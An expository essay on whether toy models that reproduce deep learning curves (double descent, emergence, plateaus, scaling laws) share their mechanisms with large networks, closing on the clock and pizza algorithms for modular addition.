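# Reproducing a Deep Learning Phenomenon versus Sharing Its Mechanism

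## Four curves and the small models that reproduce them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on the next. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a training procedure finds their values. Researchers who study that procedure repeatedly find four patterns. As networks grow, the error on new data can rise to a peak and then fall again, or a score that was no better than guessing can jump. Within a single training run, progress can stall for a long time and then come suddenly. And as size and data increase over many orders of magnitude, a network's performance improves along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

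Some very small models, a few of them simple enough to solve by hand, produce the same curves. Theorists use these small models to explain the large ones, so it matters how much we can infer from the match.

### Loss, gradient descent and initialization

Training needs a measure of failure, and that measure is the loss: a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. If the network predicts a quantity, the loss is often the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that in fact came next. Training loss is the average over the examples from which the network learns. Test loss is the average over fresh examples from the same source, and it is the figure that people care about, since a large enough network can drive its training loss to zero by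 memorizing. (Many plots show error, the share of wrong answers, in place of loss.)

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the training loss, and then nudges all the parameters at once in the direction that lowers it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as

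$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of sensitivities just described (the gradient), and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most practitioners compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch.

The parameters also need values before the first training step. Choosing these values is called initialization, and they are usually small random numbers. Simon and colleagues recount that changing only the scale of these numbers can switch a network between two ways of learning, one in which the weights hardly move although the loss falls, and another in which they grow and align with the structure of the task.

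### Four curves

A phenomenon of deep learning is a repeatable pattern in measurements of a network during or after training. Double descent is a pattern in how test error changes with model size. According to textbook statistics, the curve is U-shaped, because a model that is too small misses real structure in the data and one that is too large fits the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested much larger models and found that the error eventually falls again. The fall begins near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a simple model with an adjustable number of random features did worst with 10,000 features, one per image, when it could not classify digits at all. With more features, its error dropped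 below the lowest point of the U. A small neural network behaved in a similar way. With 4,000 training images and ten classes, its threshold was 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in networks that engineers were using at the time. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard network for recognizing images, and deliberately mislabeled 15% of the training images (label noise). Test error fell, rose and fell again as the network widened. They also kept the network fixed and plotted test error against training time. A large network's error rose around the time it came close to fitting all its training data, then fell with further training. On one set of images with clean labels, test error only flattened near the threshold, and a peak grew as label noise increased, but a harder set produced the peak without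 any noise.

Double descent is less common in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suspect that regularization, the techniques engineers use to keep a network from overfitting, removes it.

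The curve for emergent abilities plots the score on a task against scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. The paper measures scale by the number of parameters or by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 family stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose steeply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with a model of 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA family rose on the same problems only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues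 expected that better training data could lower it.

Those models are now obsolete, but the definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in nearly the same words and adds that the suddenness is contested. Part of the dispute is whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps when the grader marks answers only right or wrong, but climbs steadily under a finer measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises this question.

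When the loss from a training run is plotted against gradient descent steps, a plateau is a long, nearly flat stretch of the curve before a drop. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) describes plateaus "where barely anything seems to be happening" and notes that the drop takes far less time than the wait before it. Someone who stopped the run on a plateau could easily think learning had ended. One run is enough to show a plateau, whereas plotting test error or a task score against model size requires training many networks, one for each point.

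Power-law scaling is the most regular of the four curves. The vertical axis shows the loss on new text and the horizontal axis the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. A common formula, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) sets out term by term, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces into which a language model divides its text. A and B are constants that researchers fit to data. The powers α and β are scaling exponents: each is the power at which its part of the loss falls as parameters or data grow. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains even for an infinite model with infinite data. For language it corresponds to the entropy of the text, meaning the uncertainty about the next word that no predictor could remove, however good.

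Suppose there is so much data that the last term is negligible. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - E) = \log A - \alpha \log N$$

which is a straight line with slope −α on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. Two published fits that *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists put α at about 0.34 and 0.35. With an exponent of that size, ten times as many parameters cut the parameter term to a little under half. The improvement is slow, but it is steady enough for engineers to plan by.

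The subtraction is easy to forget, and many published plots fit a straight line to the raw loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tests the effect of this omission on six models from Pythia, a family of open language models that all trained on 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of data is fixed, the data term is constant, and the floor is E plus that term. Leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and the error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. The exponent matters here because a small model that yields a power law with the wrong exponent has not reproduced the original curve.

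Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. One candidate explanation they list is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

### Toy models

All four curves have more than one proposed cause, and many of the proposals come from toy models. The term comes from physics. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, gives the example of the Ising model of a magnet, which includes only the interactions between neighbouring atoms. It still produces the sudden loss of magnetism above a critical temperature, and for some materials it predicts that temperature. In deep learning, a toy model is a simplified network, a simplified dataset or both, which a researcher chooses in order to solve its behaviour or inspect it fully. Liu therefore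 counts both a full-sized language model trained on a made-up task and a tiny network trained on real data as toy models. The target system is the large network whose behaviour the researcher hopes to explain. When a toy model shows the same curve as the target system, the result is called a reproduction, whether or not the cause is the same.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and without a training run, a formula gives the weights that best fit the data. Its test error can also have a double-descent peak, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows a linear model's curve beside a ResNet18's.

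A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear operations between its layers. It only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, so a single matrix could compute the same output. Even so, when Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations of its training for certain starting weights in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, they found long plateaus in the error followed by rapid drops.

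The third example is a small network trained on an artificial task. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to read sixteen numbers and add each to its neighbour, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The loss plateaued and then fell abruptly to its optimum.

Large networks are hard to understand because billions of quantities change together during training, on data that nobody can characterize in simple terms. Anyone who trains one can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and Simon and colleagues argue that few sciences have such open access to their subject. A toy model reduces the number of quantities until a person can follow them. In the best case, the model can be solved exactly, and the solution shows how the curve depends on each quantity. Simon and colleagues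 compare such cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, from which physicists draw intuitions about much messier systems.

Small models also take little compute to train, so a researcher can train one hundreds of times and change a single setting each time. The researcher can design the data too, which Liu notes physicists cannot do. Gopalani and Hu chose their task partly because its best solution is known. Unlike with ordinary text, they knew which inputs each answer depends on, so they could measure at any point in training how close the network was to using the right ones.

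Because of the simplification, a deep linear network can represent only linear relations, however many layers it has. Linear regression does not learn its own features, and feature learning is a large part of what people want to understand in deep networks.

People who build toy models have been fairly careful about claiming that their models share a mechanism with deep networks. Saxe and colleagues compared their exact solution with a nonlinear network on the same task and found good agreement, but added that the agreement was probably "problem dependent". Nakkiran and colleagues called the mechanism of double descent in deep networks an important open question. They noted that linear models have an analogous peak, and said they believed "similar mechanisms may be at work". Years later, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports a rigorous account of the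 peak for linear regression and a few related models, and calls the situation for nonlinear deep networks "more complex".

In a case Liu describes, a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step) had shown an odd behaviour on a standard set of small photographs. A student he supervised reproduced the behaviour in a toy version with a simple network and two-dimensional data. It remained unclear whether the mechanisms matched, and the quantity the student had measured in the toy version did not carry over to the real one. Liu also reports that critics of such work complain that even if a result holds in both the toy model and the real one, it may hold "for entirely different reasons".

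## Why reproducing a curve is weak evidence about its cause

The critics whom Liu reports are objecting to an inference that theorists seldom write out. In full it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A large network shows curve C.
2. A toy model also shows C, and in the toy model mechanism M produces it.
3. So M produces C in the large network.

Two systems can show the same phenomenon without sharing a mechanism, which here means the parts, quantities and causal steps that produce the phenomenon in a particular system. For example, test error peaks and then falls as engineers widen a ResNet18. It does the same in linear regression, where theorists have worked out exactly why. But the ResNet18's error could still rise and fall for a different reason.

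To reach the conclusion, a theorist needs at least one more premise, that if M were at work in the large network, the network would show C. The toy model is some evidence for this premise but does not prove it, because the large network has parts that the toy model lacks, and they might cancel M's effect. Even if the premise is true, the argument has the form "if M, then C; C; therefore M", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained makes the same mistake, since a street-cleaning truck may have wet it.

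The argument would be valid if M were the only mechanism that could produce C, but no toy model can show that. Solving a toy model shows that M is enough to produce C under that model's conditions, and other mechanisms may be enough too. For example, in grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but does well on new examples only much later. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers have induced grokking by starting training with much larger weights than usual, and also by using certain concealed encodings of the data.

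### Inference to the best explanation

The argument is easier to defend as an inference to the best explanation, also known as abduction, than as a deduction. On this reading, M would explain the curve better than any other available hypothesis, so M is probably the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way, in science and in everyday life, but they still dispute the exact form of the inference and whether it is justified. The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in 1965, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so one must be able to reject all the others before drawing the conclusion.

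A reproduction does not meet Harman's condition. It supplies one hypothesis that would explain the curve and leaves the rivals where they were. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. A candidate mechanism is one that is known to be able to produce the phenomenon, though nobody has yet shown that it does so in the target system. Bayes' rule gives the probability of candidate $M_i$ once we have seen the curve:

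$$P(M_i \mid C) = \frac{P(M_i)\,P(C \mid M_i)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,P(C \mid M_j)}$$

Here $P(M_i)$ is the prior, the probability we gave the candidate beforehand, and $P(C \mid M_i)$ is the probability of seeing the curve if that candidate is the cause. The sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose five candidate mechanisms each have a prior probability of 0.2, and each predicts the curve with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, each mechanism's probability after the curve is observed is (0.2 × 0.9) / (5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18/0.90 = 0.2, the same as its prior. The result would be the same if all five predicted the curve with probability 0.99 or 0.5. A mechanism becomes more probable only if it predicts the curve better than its rivals do on average.

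Now suppose someone runs an experiment on which the candidates disagree. One of them passes with probability 0.8 and the other four with probability 0.1 each. If the result is a pass, the favoured candidate rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.67$$

and the others drop to about 0.08 each. If the result is a fail, the favoured candidate falls to about 0.05. One such experiment does more than any number of further toy models that show the same curve.

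Reproductions still provide some evidence, because they support the figure of 0.9. Before anyone solves the toy model, a theorist may have no idea whether M would produce the curve. Suppose the theorist gives even odds that M yields the curve with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1, which averages to 0.5. If each of the four rivals yields it with probability 0.9, the probability that M is the cause is about 0.12. A successful toy model raises that to 0.20, the same as each rival. A toy model that had everything M needs and still showed no peak or plateau would have lowered it to about 0.03. A successful reproduction can therefore bring a candidate up to its rivals but not past them, and a failed attempt can come close to eliminating it.

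The figure of 0.67 for the favoured candidate is too high if the list of five causes is incomplete. If a cause that nobody has thought of has a prior probability of 0.3 and passes the experiment with probability 0.1, like the other rivals, the favoured candidate ends at 0.57. The calculation also leaves out cases with more than one cause. Jeffares and van der Schaar describe such a case, the deep ensemble, in which engineers train several networks and combine their outputs. One explanation for its success is that the ensemble respects symmetries in the data that a single network does not. Another is that the networks implicitly minimize a loss as a group. Both explanations seem to hold. The useful question is then how much each mechanism contributes, and the shape of the curve is even less help in answering it.

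### Good fits and flexible models

Experimental psychologists have had a version of this dispute. In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler criticized their field's habit of supporting a mathematical theory by showing that its equations fitted the data. Many such theories had free parameters, which the theorist can set to whatever values give the best fit. Roberts later wrote in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, published on Science 2.0, that a theory that is too flexible can fit anything.

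According to Roberts and Pashler, a good fit doesn't show what readers need to know: what range of results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether the theory would have fitted any plausible outcome. They recommend working out what the theory forbids, then checking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, requires the theory to have survived a test that it might plausibly have failed.

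A toy model's equations often have few free parameters, but its builder also chooses the network, the data, the scale of the initial weights and the quantity on the vertical axis, and usually knows what curve the model should produce. If the builder wants a peak and the first version shows none, they can change the data and try again. After enough attempts, a match is likely whether or not the toy model's mechanism operates in the large network, and readers seldom hear about the versions that failed.

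The grokking curve can depend on both the experimental setup and the metric plotted. Researchers found grokking on small algorithmic datasets, such as modular arithmetic. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that, as of 2025, demonstrations on other kinds of data depended on inflating the initial weights, and that known studies without this change showed ordinary learning. They add that the curve often looks striking because it plots accuracy, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable.

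The data can also constrain a toy model only loosely. The fits to the Pythia models showed that a scaling exponent depends heavily on whether the researcher subtracts the floor, so researchers can claim that toy models with quite different exponents all match the data.

Roberts and Pashler had also said that they knew of no lasting theory whose initial support came from good fits alone. Two critics, Rodgers and Rowe, offered six, including Kepler's. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* finds flaws in the three psychological examples. It accepts the other three as successes but classes them as good practice, because everyone could see what those theories ruled out. That classification makes the original claim harder to refute, since a successful theory with clear constraints no longer counts as a counterexample. Kepler, for example, worked from observations that astronomers had already made,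 but an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus still allowed each planet very few positions. A toy model is therefore weak evidence if its builder could have accommodated a different curve just as easily, not merely because the curve was known before the model.

### Prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar constructed a deliberately absurd explanation that fits. They trained networks in two standard small settings, one that shows double descent as the network grows and one that shows grokking as training continues. They then rounded the parameters and counted how many were prime, averaging over ten random seeds. In both settings the count closely tracked test performance, even though computing it requires no test labels. They also offered a mock theory that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data lead gradient descent to favour prime-valued weights.

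The match comes from the size of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small weights has few prime weights after rounding. In the grokking experiment, most weights start as small fractions and grow only later in training, when test accuracy also rises. In the double-descent experiment, the plot shows the total number of prime weights, so it also depends on the number of parameters.

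A simple intervention would refute the prime theory. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. In such a network, multiplying all the parameters that feed a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights that leave it by ten leaves the outputs unchanged. (Simon and colleagues mention this rescaling among the symmetries of neural networks.) The rescaling would greatly change the number of primes without changing the test error, so the primes do not determine the error, however well the theory fits the curve.

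Toy models are better evidence than the prime count, because M does produce the curve in a toy model, while the prime count doesn't produce a curve in any system. But the example shows that a match is weak evidence for a theory, since the match here is excellent even though the theory is nonsense.

Jeffares and van der Schaar call the prime theory a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, meaning an explanation tailored to one phenomenon, with no reliable implications outside its original setting. They take the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to hypotheses added to a theory only to make it agree with experiment again. A broad explanatory theory, by contrast, concerns some general aspect of deep learning, and researchers can revise or refute it when a phenomenon does not fit. The paper's example is the bias-variance tradeoff, the principle behind the U-shaped curve of textbook statistics.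 This principle implies that once a model has begun to overfit, making it larger will not help. Double descent contradicts that, so researchers can use it to correct a principle that engineers also apply to models that never show the peak.

Jeffares and van der Schaar rank explanations by usefulness, and two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps anyone build a better network. For example, a full record of every activation, gradient and update accounts exactly for every curve a network produces, but they point out that it teaches nobody a general principle. Whether a toy model and a large network share a mechanism is a separate question from usefulness, but a theory's breadth matters to both. A broad theory can be tested in many settings, while a hypothesis that covers only the curve it was invented to explain can't be tested any further.

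One objection to their position is that curiosity is reason enough to study something. They reply that few people in deep learning work from curiosity alone, and cite a study of machine learning papers in which 96% stated performance as a value and over half mentioned real-world application. Another objection is that everybody knows this already. They answer that many papers still resolve a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything else, though they concede that this judgment is subjective. A harder objection is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will prove useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies and researchers routinely act on such estimates. That seems right, but they don't measure how good the estimates are.

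Their advice is also limited to what they call edge cases, phenomena such as double descent and grokking that rarely matter in practical applications. They accept that even a narrow explanation may be worth having for a phenomenon that appears widely, such as power-law scaling.

### What solvable models are good for

Simon and colleagues give the best general defence of solvable models, and it does not rest on the bad inference. They value these models as a source of candidate mechanisms and new phenomena, which researchers must then look for in realistic networks. This use of a solvable model corresponds to the step from 0.12 to 0.20 in the arithmetic above. Someone who has solved a model also knows which internal quantities M should change and in what order, and so what to measure. Simon and colleagues add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the simplified cases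 too, so solutions to those cases may help to build it.

Their own survey contains a good illustration of the risk. A linearized network is a standard network whose response to its parameters has been replaced with a straight-line approximation around the starting values θ₀:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient term depends only on the starting values, so it acts as a fixed set of features of the input x, and training reduces to linear regression on those features. Theorists can then calculate the test error accurately. Linearized networks show both double descent and power-law scaling, but their features never change, whereas networks in practice learn features from the data. Simon and colleagues note that the linearized theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs. So a model can reproduce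 two of the four curves without learning features, which is one of the most important things that large networks do. The curves may still have the same causes in both systems, but the match could not have revealed that the linearized model lacks feature learning.

A researcher can check the linearized approximation directly by comparing its output with the network's throughout training. Simon and colleagues report that the two stay close in some settings, and that recent evidence suggests fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task) is near this regime. Where the approximation holds, the solution of the simple model describes the large network itself, so there is no need to argue by analogy.

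*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt about the wider programme. The reviewer thinks it has so far mainly produced more theory that derives results experimenters had already found. The reviewer allows one exception, a set of rules for choosing training settings. The best known is μP, the maximal update parameterization, which specifies how initial weights and learning rates should change with a network's width. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, but under μP it stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the setting on a large one. The reviewer adds that researchers could have found even these rules by experiment or by rough calculation on a toy model.

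That last remark is more favorable to toy models than the reviewer seems to intend. In the discussion below the review, the reviewer goes further and suggests that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them in production. If so, these models are valuable because they gave engineers a tool, whether or not superposition explains any particular curve.

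Within days the reviewer also withdrew part of the criticism, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After more reading, the reviewer concluded that μP came from a years-old research tradition that had made falsifiable predictions, later confirmed in practice. The reviewer still dismisses linearized networks as an account of how real networks learn, and considers a theory of why large networks do well on new data far from established. The charge of retrodiction therefore holds for much of the field but not all of it.

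### Matches that carry weight

Simon and colleagues want a theory to make "unambiguous quantitative statements" that simple experiments can check, which is what the reviewer finds missing. The psychologist Paul Meehl made a similar distinction decades earlier. According to *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, his point was that testing a theory against data is a different task when the theory makes vague claims about direction instead of precise predictions like those in physics. "Test error will rise and then fall" is a claim about direction that many mechanisms could make true.

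The same arithmetic shows what precision adds. Suppose M predicts a specific value for some quantity, and an experiment would find that value with probability 0.8 if M were the cause. The four rivals predict no specific value, so under each of them the result is equally likely to be any of twenty distinguishable values, and the one M predicts has probability 0.05. If the experiment finds that value, the probability of M rises from 0.2 to 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. A match is strong evidence when it is quantitative, when it would be surprising under any other explanation, and when nobody adjusted a parameter to obtain it, because each of these conditions makes a match less likely if M is not the cause.

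The learning rate provides a real example. Take the simplest possible loss, a parabola with one parameter x and curvature s, so that L = ½sx². The gradient is sx, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta s x_t = (1-\eta s)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs, where s is the curvature. If s is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. This toy model can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

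Simon and colleagues describe experiments on real networks. Experimenters trained three architectures on small photographs, using the whole training set at each step, and tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. For each learning rate η, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. Because the experimenters chose η themselves, the formula had no free parameters to fit. When they changed η, the level changed as the formula requires. It is hard to see why an unrelated cause would produce a level of 2/η every time.

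Still, the parabola accounts for only part of the result. Beyond 2/η it predicts that training will blow up, and real networks carry on learning. Theorists had to add higher-order terms of the loss to explain this: the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. The initial climb is less well understood. Deep linear networks provably show one too, but Simon and colleagues say that a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks is still missing. Within a single experiment, then, theorists have strong evidence about why the sharpness stops where it does and little more than a reproduction of why it rises. (Even an exact number can be common to systems with quite different parts, which physicists call universality, so a precise match supports a shared mechanism only at some level of detail.)

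### Why the cause matters

People can often extend a curve a little further without knowing its cause. Engineers, for example, plan training runs with power laws that nobody can yet explain. The cause becomes important when they change something, because mechanisms that produce the same curve can produce different ones after the same intervention.

Suppose an engineer finds that a network groks and wants it to generalize sooner. If inflated initial weights cause the delay, shrinking them should remove it. But if the data encoding causes it, shrinking the weights may do nothing, and the engineer should change the encoding instead. The stakes are larger for power-law scaling. Simon and colleagues list candidate explanations that trace the exponent to the structure of the data, but they also note that it may depend on the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. How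 a laboratory should spend its money to get a steeper curve depends on which explanation is right, and the laboratory cannot determine that from a toy model that reproduces the existing slope.

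## What it means for two systems to share a mechanism

Before testing whether a toy model and a large network share a mechanism, a researcher has to define what sharing one means. A useful definition requires more than showing the same curve but less than having all the same parts. Requiring all the same parts would be too strict, because a toy model is useful only if it has far fewer. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, repeats an old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Requiring only the same curve would be too loose, because different causes can produce it.

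### Mapping a model onto its target

Philosophers of neuroscience have faced the same problem with mathematical models of the brain. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argued that such a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) specifies that the model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organizational features of the target's mechanism, and that the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components.

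One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, an equation for how people coordinate rhythmic movements of their two hands. An equation like this can predict the movements accurately even if none of its terms stands for a neuron or a muscle, but it would then meet neither part of the requirement.

The prime-number theory of test error meets only the first part, because the number of prime weights is an identifiable feature of a network but has no causal effect on its test error.

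On a strict reading, the requirement rules out any model with a term that corresponds to nothing in the target. That would exclude many toy models, which contain simplifications, such as infinitely wide layers, that no real network has. On a more workable reading, only the parts of the toy model that produce the phenomenon must correspond to something in the target.

Thompson discusses models with the opposite problem. Suppose researchers train an artificial network to classify natural sounds, and its internal activity predicts recordings from the auditory brain better than their best hand-built model does. Critics object that the researchers now have two systems they don't understand instead of one. By contrast, researchers understand a toy model completely, but they risk mistaking that for an understanding of the large network. Thompson distinguishes the feeling of understanding something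 from a correct explanation of it, and notes that a person can fully understand an incorrect theory.

### Changing a quantity in both systems

"Correspond" is still a loose word. Interventionist accounts of causation, which define a cause by what would happen if someone changed it, can make it exact. Let s be a state of the large network, meaning a list of the values of its quantities, and let h be a mapping that turns each state of the network into a state of the toy model. Let i be an intervention on the network, such as setting a group of weights to zero, and let i′ be its counterpart in the toy model. Write $N_i(s)$ for the state that the network reaches if it starts from s and someone makes the change i, and $T_{i'}$ for the same thing in the toy model. The two systems match if

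$$h\big(N_i(s)\big) = T_{i'}\big(h(s)\big)$$

for every state and every intervention on an agreed list. On the left, the researcher changes the network, lets it run and then translates the result into the toy model's terms. On the right, the researcher translates first and then makes the corresponding change in the toy model. If both routes always lead to the same place, the toy model predicts what will happen when someone interferes with the large network, as well as what it does when left alone. Real networks will satisfy the equation only approximately, so the researcher also has to decide how large an error to accept.

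The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. A mapping that sends every state of the network to a single unchanging state of the toy model would satisfy it but be worthless. The mapping therefore also has to preserve the phenomenon and the quantities that produce it. The researcher should choose the mapping before seeing the results, because otherwise they can keep adjusting it after each failure until one fits.

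Sometimes neither system is a simplified version of the other, as with two networks of the same size. The researcher then needs a third, simpler description. In general, two systems share a mechanism for a phenomenon, at a given grain, if both map in this way onto one causal description that produces the phenomenon. The toy model can itself be that description. The grain is the level of detail at which we compare the two mechanisms, and whether the systems share a mechanism often depends on it.

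### Two tills

Suppose two shops sell apples and pears at 3 dollars each. The till in shop A counts the pieces of fruit and multiplies by 3. The till in shop B multiplies the number of apples by 3 and the number of pears by 3, stores the two amounts separately, and then adds them. A customer who buys two apples and four pears pays 18 dollars in either shop.

A coarse description of the tills includes only the number of apples, the number of pears and the bill. At this level of detail, the two tills share a mechanism because they charge the same amount for every purchase. For example, if the customer takes a fifth pear, both charge 21 dollars.

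We can also compare what happens inside the tills. For the original purchase, till A's count is 6, and till B's registers hold 6 and 12. Adding till B's registers and dividing by 3 translates them into a count, which is also 6. If someone subtracts 6 from till B's apple register, its bill falls to 12 dollars. The translated count falls by 2, and subtracting 2 from till A's count also gives a bill of 12 dollars. So the tills still match, even though till B has two registers where till A has one.

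The two tills stop matching if we treat the apple register as a separate quantity. If someone jams that register at zero, apples become free in shop B, but pears still cost 3 dollars. No single change to till A's count has this effect for every purchase, because the count doesn't distinguish apples from pears.

Which of these answers to use depends on the purpose. A customer needs only the coarse description, while someone repairing till B needs one that includes the registers. Similarly, if an engineer plans to change the amount of label noise in a network's training data, a toy model must have a counterpart of label noise and respond to it correctly, but it may not need a counterpart of each layer. It would need those counterparts if the engineer planned to remove a layer. A claim that two systems have the same mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

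Simon and colleagues deliberately aim for a coarse theory that mainly describes aggregate statistics of learning, and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as big as the world. That seems reasonable for explaining a loss curve, which is itself an aggregate statistic. But such a theory could be right about the curve and still be of little help to someone who wants to edit a particular circuit.

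Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit of neurons that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and found that very different circuit parameters gave similar rhythms. These circuits have different mechanisms if described by their individual parameter values, but they might share one if described only by which cells inhibit which others and in what order they fire. The similar rhythms aren't enough to establish whether they do. Testing this would require making the same change to two of the circuits, such as halving the strength of the same connection. If one circuit kept its rhythm and the other lost it, the two would not share a mechanism under any description that includes the strength of that connection.

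### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks are a harder case because the comparison involves the steps of a computation and not just parameter values. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. They reported that networks with perfect accuracy could be using quite different algorithms.

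The two main algorithms start in the same way. The network learns an embedding for each number, which is the list of values that represents it internally. After training, the embeddings often form circles. On one of these circles, the number a has the position

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where the whole number k sets how far round the circle each number is from the next. Networks usually learn several circles with different values of k. An ordinary clock face is the same thing with 12 in place of 59 and k = 1.

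The clock algorithm adds the angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which together make 390°, or a full turn plus 30°. That is the position of 1, the correct remainder. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it would need the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how close c is to the resulting point:

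$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Every product in the identities multiplies a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs, can compute these products because its weights depend on the inputs. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described the clock algorithm in a transformer trained on this task.

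The pizza algorithm needs no multiplication of that kind. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, somewhere inside the circle. On a clock face, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 3. The numbers 8 and 10 also make 6 (18 less 12), and their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, towards 9, so it lies on the same line extended. Every sum has its own line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. In symbols, the midpoint is

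$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The angle here is half what it should be, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre. Taking absolute values corrects both problems, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and ReLU units can compute absolute values easily. The final score is approximately

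$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

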